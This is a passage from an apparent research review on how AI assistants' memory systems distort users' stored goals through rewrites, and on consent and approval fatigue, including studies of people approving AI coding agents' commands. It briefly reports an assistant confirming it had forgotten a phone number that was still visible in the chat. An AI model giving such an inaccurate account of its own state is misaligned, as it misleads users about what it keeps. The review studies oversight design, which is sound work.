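Neither study isolates goals or tracks one entry through successive rewrites. To support the case for logs, notices or approval, researchers most need to take a goal in the user's own words, line up every later version of it, and ask the user which versions they would reject. Liu and Zhao followed records through several rewrites, but only in test conversations, where there was no real user to ask. The donated files came from real people and contained both messages and memory entries, but the researchers didn't ask those people whether the entries were right.

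Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, the month the other paper appeared, so both papers' records predate the June redesign. The records also cover only the notes that ChatGPT wrote during chats. Zaman and Hoque often describe these notes as the product of background synthesis, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the notes come from the older list of saved memories. Repeating the work on today's ChatGPT may be harder because, as far as they know, its export no longer includes memory entries. If they are right, outside researchers can't use donated exports to check the current system, which most needs checking. Zaman and Hoque also found no memory field in their own exports from Claude or Gemini, although Anthropic says that Claude's exports include all memory data.

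The donors were also unusual in that they used ChatGPT a lot, knew how to export their data and were willing to show their conversations to strangers. Such people may be more likely than others to give ChatGPT explicit memory commands. In that case, the share of memories saved automatically would be even higher among ordinary users.

### What users believe about memory

Exported files can't show whether people understand what is happening to their information. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* by interviewing 18 people in China. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up stored text and adding it to a model's input.) They held the interviews online, in Chinese, and focused on ChatGPT. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. The participants were between 19 and 27 years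 old, and most were students, often of engineering or design. They probably knew more about chatbots than the average user.

Many participants had only a vague or mistaken idea of how memory works. Two thought it lasted only for a single conversation. Two others suspected that the assistant remembered things because the company trained its model on their chats. One participant wasn't sure that a memory function existed, and even an AI researcher in the group had never used it.

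The belief that memory ends with the chat is understandable, since this was true of ChatGPT until 2024, but it is also the most harmful one when ChatGPT has stored a goal. Someone who believes it has no reason to check what ChatGPT recorded in March. If the marathon advice seems strange in August, they will probably blame the model or their own question.

Of the participants who knew about memory, one felt that it summarised too much and thought that users should edit their memories themselves, with "no need for the LLM to refine". Another worried that updates would cover up earlier information. A third had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants didn't know such tools existed.

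Two participants independently asked for safeguards that the products lack. One wanted a notification of "what memory was replaced". Another imagined approving each change through a warning icon that would show the update and let the user accept or reject it. Neither had used such a feature, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would still read the warnings after a month.

Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, heard similar things in interviews with eight people, most of whom used AI companions or role-play apps. One user's companion brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another user complained that however openly they expressed themselves, the companion still thought they were "very guarded". A third said theirs treated them as introverted in every situation, although correcting it sometimes helped. The marathon record similarly changed from a plan to a "committed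 runner". Some of the users wanted to inspect and correct what the companion had stored, and one wanted it to ask before using a memory. The sample is too small and too focused on companion and role-play apps to show how common any of this is among users of general assistants.

### Whether people find the memory page

None of these studies reports how often people open the memory page in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or how often they correct an entry. The nearest evidence is in *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which compared a conventional memory system with a prototype that keeps chosen subjects out of memory. In the conventional version, each of the 15 participants got a made-up account with 12 saved memories and 8 past conversations. They sent a prepared message containing sensitive information, then imagined that they didn't want the assistant to keep it. They could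 take any action, or none.

Only three of the 15 participants found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. With so few participants, the result is compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 48 percent. The program was also unfamiliar to them, and people may find the page more easily in an app they open every day. However, the participants knew there was something to remove. A person whose remembered goal has been distorted usually doesn't know this, so they have less reason to look. An edit log on the memory page would not have helped the 12 participants who never found the page.

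Users can reasonably try asking the assistant to change its memory, since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe this as an option, but it can leave them unsure whether it worked. One participant told the assistant to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." The number was still visible further up in the chat.

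Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 people who had at some point wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Participants often didn't know whether the assistant had saved the information at all. Some struggled to find the right entry in a long list, and others deleted it and still wondered whether it was gone. The survey excluded people who had never wanted an assistant to forget anything, so it can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

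The 84 requests that Dash and colleagues counted in the donated ChatGPT histories could include requests to forget as well as to remember, so few people seem to have explicitly asked ChatGPT to delete a memory. But the search would have missed a correction such as "No, only if my knee holds up", and it couldn't detect edits that people made on the settings page.

### Users who want their exact words kept

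A few users keep a very close watch on what their assistant remembers. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user called Deltarune objected that an automatic summary can't preserve details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as saved memories can, and exceptions and priorities are what the marathon record lost.

Others in the thread agreed. One had used saved memories for working rules, such as having ChatGPT patch a draft instead of rewriting it, and had chosen ChatGPT over Claude largely because of this control. This user asked for a version history and a way to pin exact memories "so they aren't rewritten, merged, or abstracted away". In another post, a user warned that detailed notes about a business could shrink to "the user works in jewelry", and asked OpenAI to preserve facts that are dormant but still important. A condition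 that someone mentions once in March fits that description.

Someone who signed as Mark G. and gave no role replied that the summary wasn't meant to replace saved memories, and later said that the team would receive the feedback.

The thread is evidence that some people want fixed wording and a record of changes, but it doesn't show how many do, because satisfied users rarely start forum threads about memory. Most of the complaints are also about instructions for work, which the users had worded themselves and knew well enough to notice when the wording was lost. If ChatGPT picked up a goal from a passing remark, the user may never have seen the first version and so may have nothing to compare the summary with.

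## Tests of how language models change text they are asked to maintain

In experiments, researchers can compare a text's original wording with its latest version because they choose the original and have a model update it. Most of the texts they use are work documents, customer-service records or lessons from solving puzzles, and few are personal goals. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how rewrites go wrong than for predicting how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would damage a personal goal such as a marathon plan.

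### How a faithful-looking rewrite loses a condition

Some of the loss comes from shortening. When space is limited, a model may drop a condition such as "only if my knee holds up" because it looks like a detail, even though the whole plan depends on it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call the preference for short, general wording "brevity bias". They cite earlier work in which software kept rewriting the instructions for a testing task and repeatedly produced lines like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction is correct but would suit almost any program, just as "values family" would suit almost any marathon runner.

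Merging similar entries causes a different kind of loss. *PSD* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, prints the prompt that its system uses to merge entries. The model may merge a new entry into an old one only if both concern the same fact, event or plan, not merely the same topic. It must then write "a clean, merged factual value combining the old and new information seamlessly". This instruction may lead the model to drop conditions, because they make sentences less clean. For example, suppose the old entry says that the user will run a marathon in October if their knee holds up, and the new one says that they have paid the entry fee. The model might write "Has entered an October marathon", but people often pay for a race and still plan to pull out if they get hurt. The fields that the model fills in don't include the original text of either entry.

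*From Long Context to Selective Memory* points out that merging can also lose the order of events. For example, "Has had knee pain and has run 30 kilometres" could describe someone who recovered from knee pain and then ran 30 kilometres, or someone whose knee began to hurt after the run.

Another rule is to let the latest remark replace earlier ones. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a memory system that gives some kinds of facts a slot, so that "Likes sushi" replaces "Likes pizza". The system sensibly avoids hasty replacement, so "Thinking about moving to London" leaves "lives in Istanbul" in force, while "moved to London" replaces it. This works well for home cities, because a person usually has one at a time, but less well for goals, because a new remark about a goal often covers only part of it. A user who writes in May, "I'm definitely doing the marathon", may mean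 that they have stopped hesitating about the entry fee, not that they would run on an injured knee.

In the same system, facts rank lower as they age. The basic half-life is 12 days for both health and personal projects, though a fact's rank also depends on how often the system uses it. Questions about shoes and pacing could therefore keep the race near the top while the remark about the knee drops in rank. The stored words would still be correct, but the assistant might never retrieve them.

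### When a suggestion becomes the user's decision

A memory system can also infer an aim from something the user never said. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using 350 pairs made from 50 customer-service histories from airlines, shops and phone companies. Both versions in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in only one of them. In the other, it comes from elsewhere, such as a suggestion by the assistant or the output of a tool, and the user never adopts it.

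Seven language models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. Another model judged whether each memory gave a claim more authority than its source justified, for example by recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. On average, it happened in 17.8 percent of the cases in which the user hadn't endorsed the claim, ranging from 5.2 percent with GPT-5.5 to 30.4 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates understate the problem because the models left most of the unendorsed claims out of memory. Of the 26 percent they kept, roughly two thirds had gained authority. The one combination without an error kept no unendorsed claims.

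If ChatGPT suggested a spring marathon as a follow-up and the user said nothing about it, saving the memory "Planning a spring marathon" would be the kind of mistake current models make. It would be hard to spot because the user had already seen the words.

The models also kept only 61.5 percent of the claims that users stated directly, although each claim contained a value that a later task would need. They could write at most 16 memories per history, so some omissions were reasonable.

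Better instructions helped a lot. When Zhan and colleagues marked the important passage and required the models to keep it, 55.8 percent of the unendorsed claims gained authority. When they also told the models to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had agreed, the figure fell to 9.9 percent, and the models kept nearly as many claims as before. A company could add such an instruction to its prompt immediately. But the researchers knew which passage mattered and marked it for the models, whereas nobody marks the sentence about the knee in a real chat about running shoes.

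### Rewriting everything or editing one item

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested an AI agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The agent kept a "cheatsheet" of lessons and rewrote all of it after each task. At step 60, the cheatsheet was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the cheatsheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored with no cheatsheet. The researchers call this "context collapse".

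Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own method avoids whole rewrites. The model writes only the new item, and ordinary software adds it to a list, so earlier items keep their wording. The researchers ran their system with and without these itemised updates. Averaged over two measures of task completion, it scored 70.3 percent with them and 56.9 percent without. An agent that had no such notes scored 53.3 percent, so most of the benefit of having notes depended on not rewriting them.

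A user would probably notice if their memory page shrank to a paragraph overnight, but the losses that matter for goals are a few words long, and this experiment didn't measure those. It still gives some reason to prefer separate entries, like Claude's, to a summary that a background process rewrites, like ChatGPT's. Separate entries have less of an advantage if the assistant rewrites a whole entry whenever it changes part of it, and Anthropic doesn't say how Claude edits entries.

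Itemised lists preserve mistakes along with everything else. On a test of labelling financial documents, where the system got no feedback on which answers were right, the itemised notes lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent. Assistants rarely get reliable feedback on stored goals either, since people seldom report slightly unsuitable training advice. The method also removes near-duplicates by comparing their meaning, so it could treat "Wants to run a marathon in October" and the same sentence with a condition about the knee as duplicates and lose the condition.

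Models don't make small edits by default, at least in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 working bug fixes in which five leading models had changed far more code than necessary. In 63.2 percent of them, the model had solved the whole task again instead of fixing only the fault, and in 34.7 percent it had changed the program's outputs or side effects. These percentages describe only the heavily edited fixes, so they don't show how common over-editing is. In tests of one family of models, larger models didn't reliably make smaller changes, but telling a model to preserve the original code helped consistently. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested chains of translations and reports that distortion built up along the chain, but that tighter instructions and less random output reduced it.

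### Twenty edits to a working document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used reversible edits to measure damage without paying people to read thousands of documents. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. They ran 19 models through ten such round trips in a row, or twenty edits, on real documents from 52 fields.

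The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25 percent of the content by the end. The average across all 19 models was 50 percent. The scoring depended on the type of document, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower a recipe's score far more than listing its ingredients in a different order.

Models got through many round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These failures accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. By the twentieth edit, they had occurred in 38 percent of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 percent of those with GPT-5.4. If memory updates behave the same way, a user who checks every one will mostly see harmless changes and occasionally a bad one.

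Better models also made errors that were harder to notice. The weaker models mostly deleted items, while the leading ones mostly kept items but got them wrong. A reader is more likely to notice that butter is missing from a recipe than that the amount has changed. Replacing a condition about the knee with "has a knee injury" is one of these less noticeable errors.

A stored goal would probably be damaged less, because the edits in this test were much heavier than normal memory updates and the documents were longer than most people's memory lists. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 percent when the document had about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 percent when it had 10,000. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 percent on the main test and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5 percent, so models newer than those of spring 2026 probably do better.

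Giving a model a way to make small edits may not be enough if it can still replace everything. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, which should allow targeted changes. The models did worse with these tools, by an average of six points. This seems to contradict the case for itemised edits, but the models could still rewrite whole files, and often did. In the AppWorld experiment, the software prevented such rewrites.

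### How small losses add up

Suppose each rewrite of a goal starts from the previous version and keeps 95 percent of its conditions, priorities and dates. After ten rewrites, about 60 percent of that detail (0.95^10) would be left. The 95 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for stored goals.

The same calculation gives the chance that a particular condition survives. The marathon goal had three details worth keeping: the month, the knee and the children. If each has a 60 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, there is about a 22 percent chance that all three survive.

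The number of rewrites matters as much as the rate. A system that rewrites its notes every night would do so about 150 times between March and August.

| Detail kept by each rewrite | After 10 rewrites | After 30 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | Less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 86% |

The top right figure is surely too pessimistic, because on most nights there would be nothing new to record about the marathon, and a well-designed system would leave the sentence unchanged. Still, it shows that a nightly process has to be extremely accurate to be safe for half a year.

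In practice, losses also tend to slow down. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 percent after the first two edits in the document test. If it had kept losing the same proportion every two edits, it would have ended at about 56 percent, but it ended at 71.5. Presumably the fragile parts of a text are lost early and the sturdier parts remain. If the condition is fragile, it may be lost before the slowdown.

Losses need not compound if the system rebuilds each version from the original chats. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without notes, and had it write down lessons. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it instead updated them after each puzzle,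 it solved only about 53 percent by the tenth round.

Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved could exaggerate a drop, because some successes are luck. But the model showed no drop on the same puzzles when it used the one-pass lessons, so the step-by-step updating is the likelier cause. The researchers suggest that later rewrites build on early mistakes. They also found that a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies, as in the marathon example, and the model then uses it where it doesn't belong.

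Letting stronger models manage their own notes delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In a longer series of puzzles, an agent using GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, reached 80 with it, and fell to 68 by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, the score rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, so the notes still helped. In another version of the experiment, agents could either keep the raw records, which correspond to the source quote for a stored goal, or summarise them. They mostly kept the records, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

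Rebuilding from the originals also has limits. If the instructions favour whatever the user mentions most often, every rebuild, including the first, will drop the same condition. Later rebuilds wouldn't add to the loss or correct it. The method also needs the original chats, which some users delete.

It is unclear which approach ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's general description of dreaming sounds like rebuilding, but its example of the Singapore trip sounds like editing the previous version. Depending on the approach, a condition from March could have one chance to disappear or 150.

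### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. It used these tests to compare the 2026 system with its two predecessors.

To test whether the model recalls facts about a user, OpenAI gives it a prompt that requires one. In its example, someone asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and the model has to remember which camera they own. A test of preferences might ask for meal suggestions for a user who once said they were vegetarian. To test whether the model stays current, OpenAI uses prompts where the right answer depends on how much time has passed. OpenAI reports that the new system recalls relevant facts better and calls the gain on the time-based prompts "a substantial lift", but its text gives no figure for either.

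The marathon record could pass all three of these tests even after losing its condition and its priority. A record that reads "Training for an October marathon; has a knee injury; values family" would still give the assistant context for a question about shoes and let it respect a preference for family-friendly races. After October, a system that tracks the date would put the race in the past tense. The tests are still reasonable, because an assistant that failed them would be annoying to use.

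The vegetarian example is an easier test than many goals would be, because it applies to every meal and is one word long, which leaves hardly anything to shorten. A person who is vegetarian except at their grandmother's house would be a better test, because a summary could drop the exception and the assistant would still give the right answer nearly every day of the year.

An overall score can hide this problem even when a test includes some conditions. If 5 of 100 questions depend on a condition, an assistant that had lost every condition could still score 95 percent. Ding and colleagues make the same point about memory summaries in general, which can lose the one date or name that a later action needs and still do well on average recall.

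LifecycleBench, an independent test that Mullick and Tüzün published with their memory system, examines updating more closely. It has 516 questions about 40 invented people whose circumstances change. Their system passed 76.9 percent, against 61 percent for Mem0, a widely used memory tool. The pass rate was 75.8 percent when the retrieved memories contained no outdated facts and 6 percent when they did, which strongly supports OpenAI's concern with staleness. However, the examples that Mullick and Tüzün give for their categories, such as a rent increase, a finished thesis or a flight that has left, concern whether a fact is still current. The condition about the knee was current all summer and went missing because of how the assistant summarised it.

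A test for goals could borrow Zhan and colleagues' paired design. Researchers would write two histories that differ only in whether the user attached a condition to the goal, then let the assistant update its memory for several simulated months. They would then ask it for advice on a day when the condition applies and on a day when it doesn't. An assistant that had kept the condition would tell the user who set it to rest a sore knee and reconsider the race, and would give both users the same training plan when nothing hurt.

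## What happens when people are asked for permission again and again

Asking a user to approve each change to a stored goal can protect the goal only if the user still reads the requests after seeing dozens of them. The closest evidence comes from cookie banners, phone permissions, security warnings, hospital alerts and tools that ask before an AI agent acts. People agree to most of these requests, often within seconds. But in 2013, more than nine in ten people heeded the Firefox browser's warnings about malicious software.

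*Consent fatigue* is the tendency to answer requests for permission less carefully as the requests multiply. It can involve a decision, because a person who has read thirty harmless requests may reasonably conclude that the next isn't worth reading. *Habituation*, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, involves no decision, as when someone stops hearing a clock.

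People approve things carelessly for at least three reasons. They may not see the request, they may click without judging it, or they may agree because they think they would lose too much by refusing. Each reason needs its own remedy. A more prominent request helps people who overlook it but may only annoy those who click by reflex. People who fear losing something need a way to refuse and lose less.

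### Why people click on cookie banners

All three reasons came up in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed visitors to a German shopping website about its cookie banner. Of the 49 respondents who had left the banner alone, 20 said they hadn't seen it. Of the 61 who had clicked on it, 44 said it annoyed them, 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, and 13 clicked out of habit. (Respondents could give several reasons.) In fact, the site stayed open to people who declined or ignored the banner. Only 110 people answered the survey, too few to show how common each reason is.

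The clicks are stronger evidence. Over about four months, the researchers showed different banners to 82,890 visitors. One version listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. Among visitors who made a choice, 0.16 percent accepted every category when the boxes started out empty, compared with 83.55 percent when they started out ticked. In logs of about three million decisions from a company that supplies banners to other websites, the figures were 5.59 and 98.84 percent.

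The website assigned the banners in rotation, so the two groups are very unlikely to have differed this much in their views on advertising. Most visitors who responded apparently pressed the button that closed the banner and accepted the boxes as they were already set. The median visitor took 7 or 8 seconds to submit a choice on the more detailed banners.

Users who answer carelessly therefore end up with the default, which need not be approval. If closing a memory request accepted the new wording, they would approve nearly every rewrite. If closing it kept the old wording, they would block legitimate updates as well as distorting rewrites, and ChatGPT might keep suggesting takeaway in Singapore to someone who had returned home long ago.

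The effort of refusing also affects the answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight consent banner designs on 40 people, using a browser add-on that inserted the banners into web pages. (The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.) Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Using a barrier in front of the page instead of a banner made no difference. An experiment with 40 people could have missed a small effect, but this result doesn't support the idea that forcing people to answer makes them think harder.

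Nouwens and colleagues also collected the banner designs of 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements they drew from European law. Many people have therefore formed their habits on banners that didn't offer a fair choice, and they would bring those habits even to an honest memory request.

None of these results shows that people chose wrongly by their own standards. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, came closer to showing this with an experiment on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. Regret would be a useful measure for stored goals too.

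Habits may carry over from one kind of request to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which most people click past when they install a program. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less likely to accept. The researchers inferred that people had become habituated to licence agreements and were responding to the look of the dialog. These users had sought out a privacy tool, so they probably cared about privacy more than most people. If the inference is right, users could answer even an assistant's first memory request carelessly, because they have already clicked through many similar dialogs.

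### Permissions that few people understood

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or text messages, just before installation. Users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users about what they had looked at the last time they installed an app, and 17.5 percent mentioned permissions. People tend to overstate their concern for security, so the researchers also watched people install a coupon app. Of the 24 whose attention they could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten didn't know the list existed.

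Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Consent fatigue is a plausible explanation, since about 90 percent of apps triggered the list. One participant had worried about apps knowing her location until so many requested it that her concern faded. She may have tired of being asked, or concluded from experience that the permission was usually harmless.

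Most people wouldn't have understood the list even if they had read it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Nearly a third thought the permission to place phone calls let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Android displayed that permission under the heading "Services that cost you money", which may have misled them.

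Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this attentive minority could protect everyone else by writing about suspicious permissions in app reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. This approach wouldn't work for stored goals, because many people install the same app, but only the marathon user knows whether "values family" is a fair record of what they meant in March.

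### Warnings that people heed

A high approval rate can also be justified. If nearly all requests are harmless, someone who approves nearly all of them is nearly always right. The best support for this reading comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded how people responded to more than 25 million full-page security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users could either turn back or continue to the website.

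| Warning | Share of warnings after which users continued |
|---|---|
| Firefox: malicious software | 7.2% |
| Firefox: fake website that steals passwords | 9.1% |
| Chrome: fake website that steals passwords | 18.0% |
| Chrome: malicious software | 23.2% |
| Firefox: website's identity not confirmed | 33.0% |
| Chrome: website's identity not confirmed | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious software and fake websites were almost always right. The warnings about identity could mean that an attacker was intercepting the connection, but they also appeared when a website's owner had set up the server badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered such false alarms. People heeded the reliable warnings and were more willing to ignore the unreliable ones, which is a sensible policy, but the study can't prove that reliability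 was their reason, because the warnings also differed in wording and stakes.

The gap between 33 and 70 percent is partly due to how often each browser showed its warning. Firefox could remember that a user trusted a website, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one website and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would show her two warnings and record that she continued past half of them. Chrome would show her ten and record 90 percent, although she made the same choices. An assistant that asked a user every week to approve the same marathon goal could inflate its approval rate in the same way.

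The browser data also show signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8 percent of identity warnings of the most common type, but only 57.4 percent of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as frequent. They also clicked through the common type faster. Nearly half of the people who continued past an identity warning of any type did so within 1.5 seconds. Some may have recognised a familiar website with a known fault, but 1.5 seconds is hardly enough to read an unfamiliar warning.

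Even people who paused rarely looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of the identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. If a memory request showed only the new wording and put the old wording behind a link, most users would probably approve the change without comparing the two.

People do respond to better warnings. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning, and the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent.

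### Habituation in brain scans and at the doctor's

Click rates can't show whether people have stopped noticing a warning or have noticed it and dismissed it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to look for the difference. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that. It fell less with "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next.

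Some of the same researchers studied habituation over a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). They combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate field experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and heeded the permission warnings less as time went on. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings varied in appearance, and they still heeded most warnings at the end.

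Three weeks is short compared with a goal that runs from March to October, and people might eventually get used to the variation too. Changing the colours and layout only helps people notice a request. The marathon user could read "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" closely in a striking font and still see nothing wrong with it.

Medicine has a longer record of how professionals respond to repeated warnings, such as software alerts that a new prescription may interact with a patient's other drugs. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, since a doctor may already know about the interaction and be monitoring it.

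Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It fell by a further 10 percent for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if exposure alone made clinicians less responsive.

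This suggests that people can keep answering a request carefully for a long time if it doesn't arrive with many others or repeat what they already know. The evidence is observational and comes from trained professionals, and patients with more reminders may also have had more complicated problems. But it counts against the idea that repeated requests always lose their effect eventually.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

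Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user first. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a model, rather than the user, checks these actions. Anthropic made the change because users accepted 93 percent of the requests and constant clicking led to "approval fatigue", according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97 percent. This may not be a real increase, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures in the same way.

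Neither figure shows how carefully people read. If 3 of every 100 commands are bad, a developer who refuses only those approves 97 percent, but so does one who refuses three harmless commands and approves all the bad ones. Anthropic says most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks to find out whether they would notice a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

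The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like consent fatigue. But fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have brought the habit from other software, or they may not have cared much because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own machines might reject dangerous commands more often.

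The comparison between early and late requests also has a weakness, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the result supported its decision to make automatic checking the default for most individual and team subscribers. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

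Another figure from Anthropic is more encouraging for memory requests. Claude Code can show users a plan and ask for approval before a larger task, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Some rejections are probably requests for small changes, so the figure doesn't mean that two in five plans were bad. But users evidently read the plans, even though they approve almost every individual command. A plan describes the expected result in terms users can judge, and a better plan may save hours of work.

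The 97 percent figure also excludes requests that users had turned off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these people had at least one rule so broad that it allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely. People who find the requests tiresome can thus turn them off instead of just answering carelessly, which removes the safeguard even in the rare case where they would have wanted it.

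Users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reported on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

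These users may have switched to another kind of supervision, in which they watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong. They may also just have been adjusting the product to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledges in a text that the Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who dislike working this way may give up long before their 750th session.

Supervising an assistant by interrupting it suits programming, where a mistake often shows up within minutes as a failed test or a missing file. Users can't supervise background synthesis this way because they don't see it happening.

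### What carries over to stored goals

Memory requests would probably be much less frequent than coding requests. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. The ChatGPT users whom Dash and colleagues studied had about 32 memory entries each, over histories of at least 90 days. If ChatGPT had asked them about each entry, they would have seen at most about one request every three days on average, and it would have taken more than four months to reach 50. Attention also seems to recover partly overnight. Memory requests alone might therefore not cause much fatigue, although heavy users would see more of them and background synthesis could add an unknown number.

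Even though memory requests are infrequent, people bring habits to them from elsewhere. Someone who has spent years closing cookie banners may treat a memory request the same way, especially if it has a highlighted "Accept" button and appears while they are asking what to eat before a long run.

Approval requests about personal goals should be easier to understand than those about Android permissions or dangerous commands. A phone owner may not know what "read phone state and identity" means, and a developer may misjudge an unfamiliar command. The marathon user is the best authority on whether they would run on a painful knee, and needs no technical knowledge to answer.

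The user's authority to approve changes helps only if the request makes clear what would change. The same rewrite of a goal could be presented as "Save 'Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury'?" or as "Stop treating a sore knee as a reason to cancel the marathon?" The first description fits the user, but most people in the user's position would refuse the second request. Security warnings at least tell people that something may be wrong, while a distorted goal can sound flattering.

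Users should also lose less by refusing a memory change than by refusing an app's permissions, because they keep the assistant and the old wording stays in place. Fear of losing access would then give them little reason to approve changes carelessly. That fear could return if an assistant suggested that its advice would get worse without the update, or asked again every few days until the user gave in.

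A memory request is worse than many security warnings in that users get almost no feedback on their answers. If the marathon user approves the shortened record, nothing visible happens. The next ten answers about shoes and pacing will be fine, and the user will conclude that approving memory changes is safe. People learn much the same thing from cookie banners.

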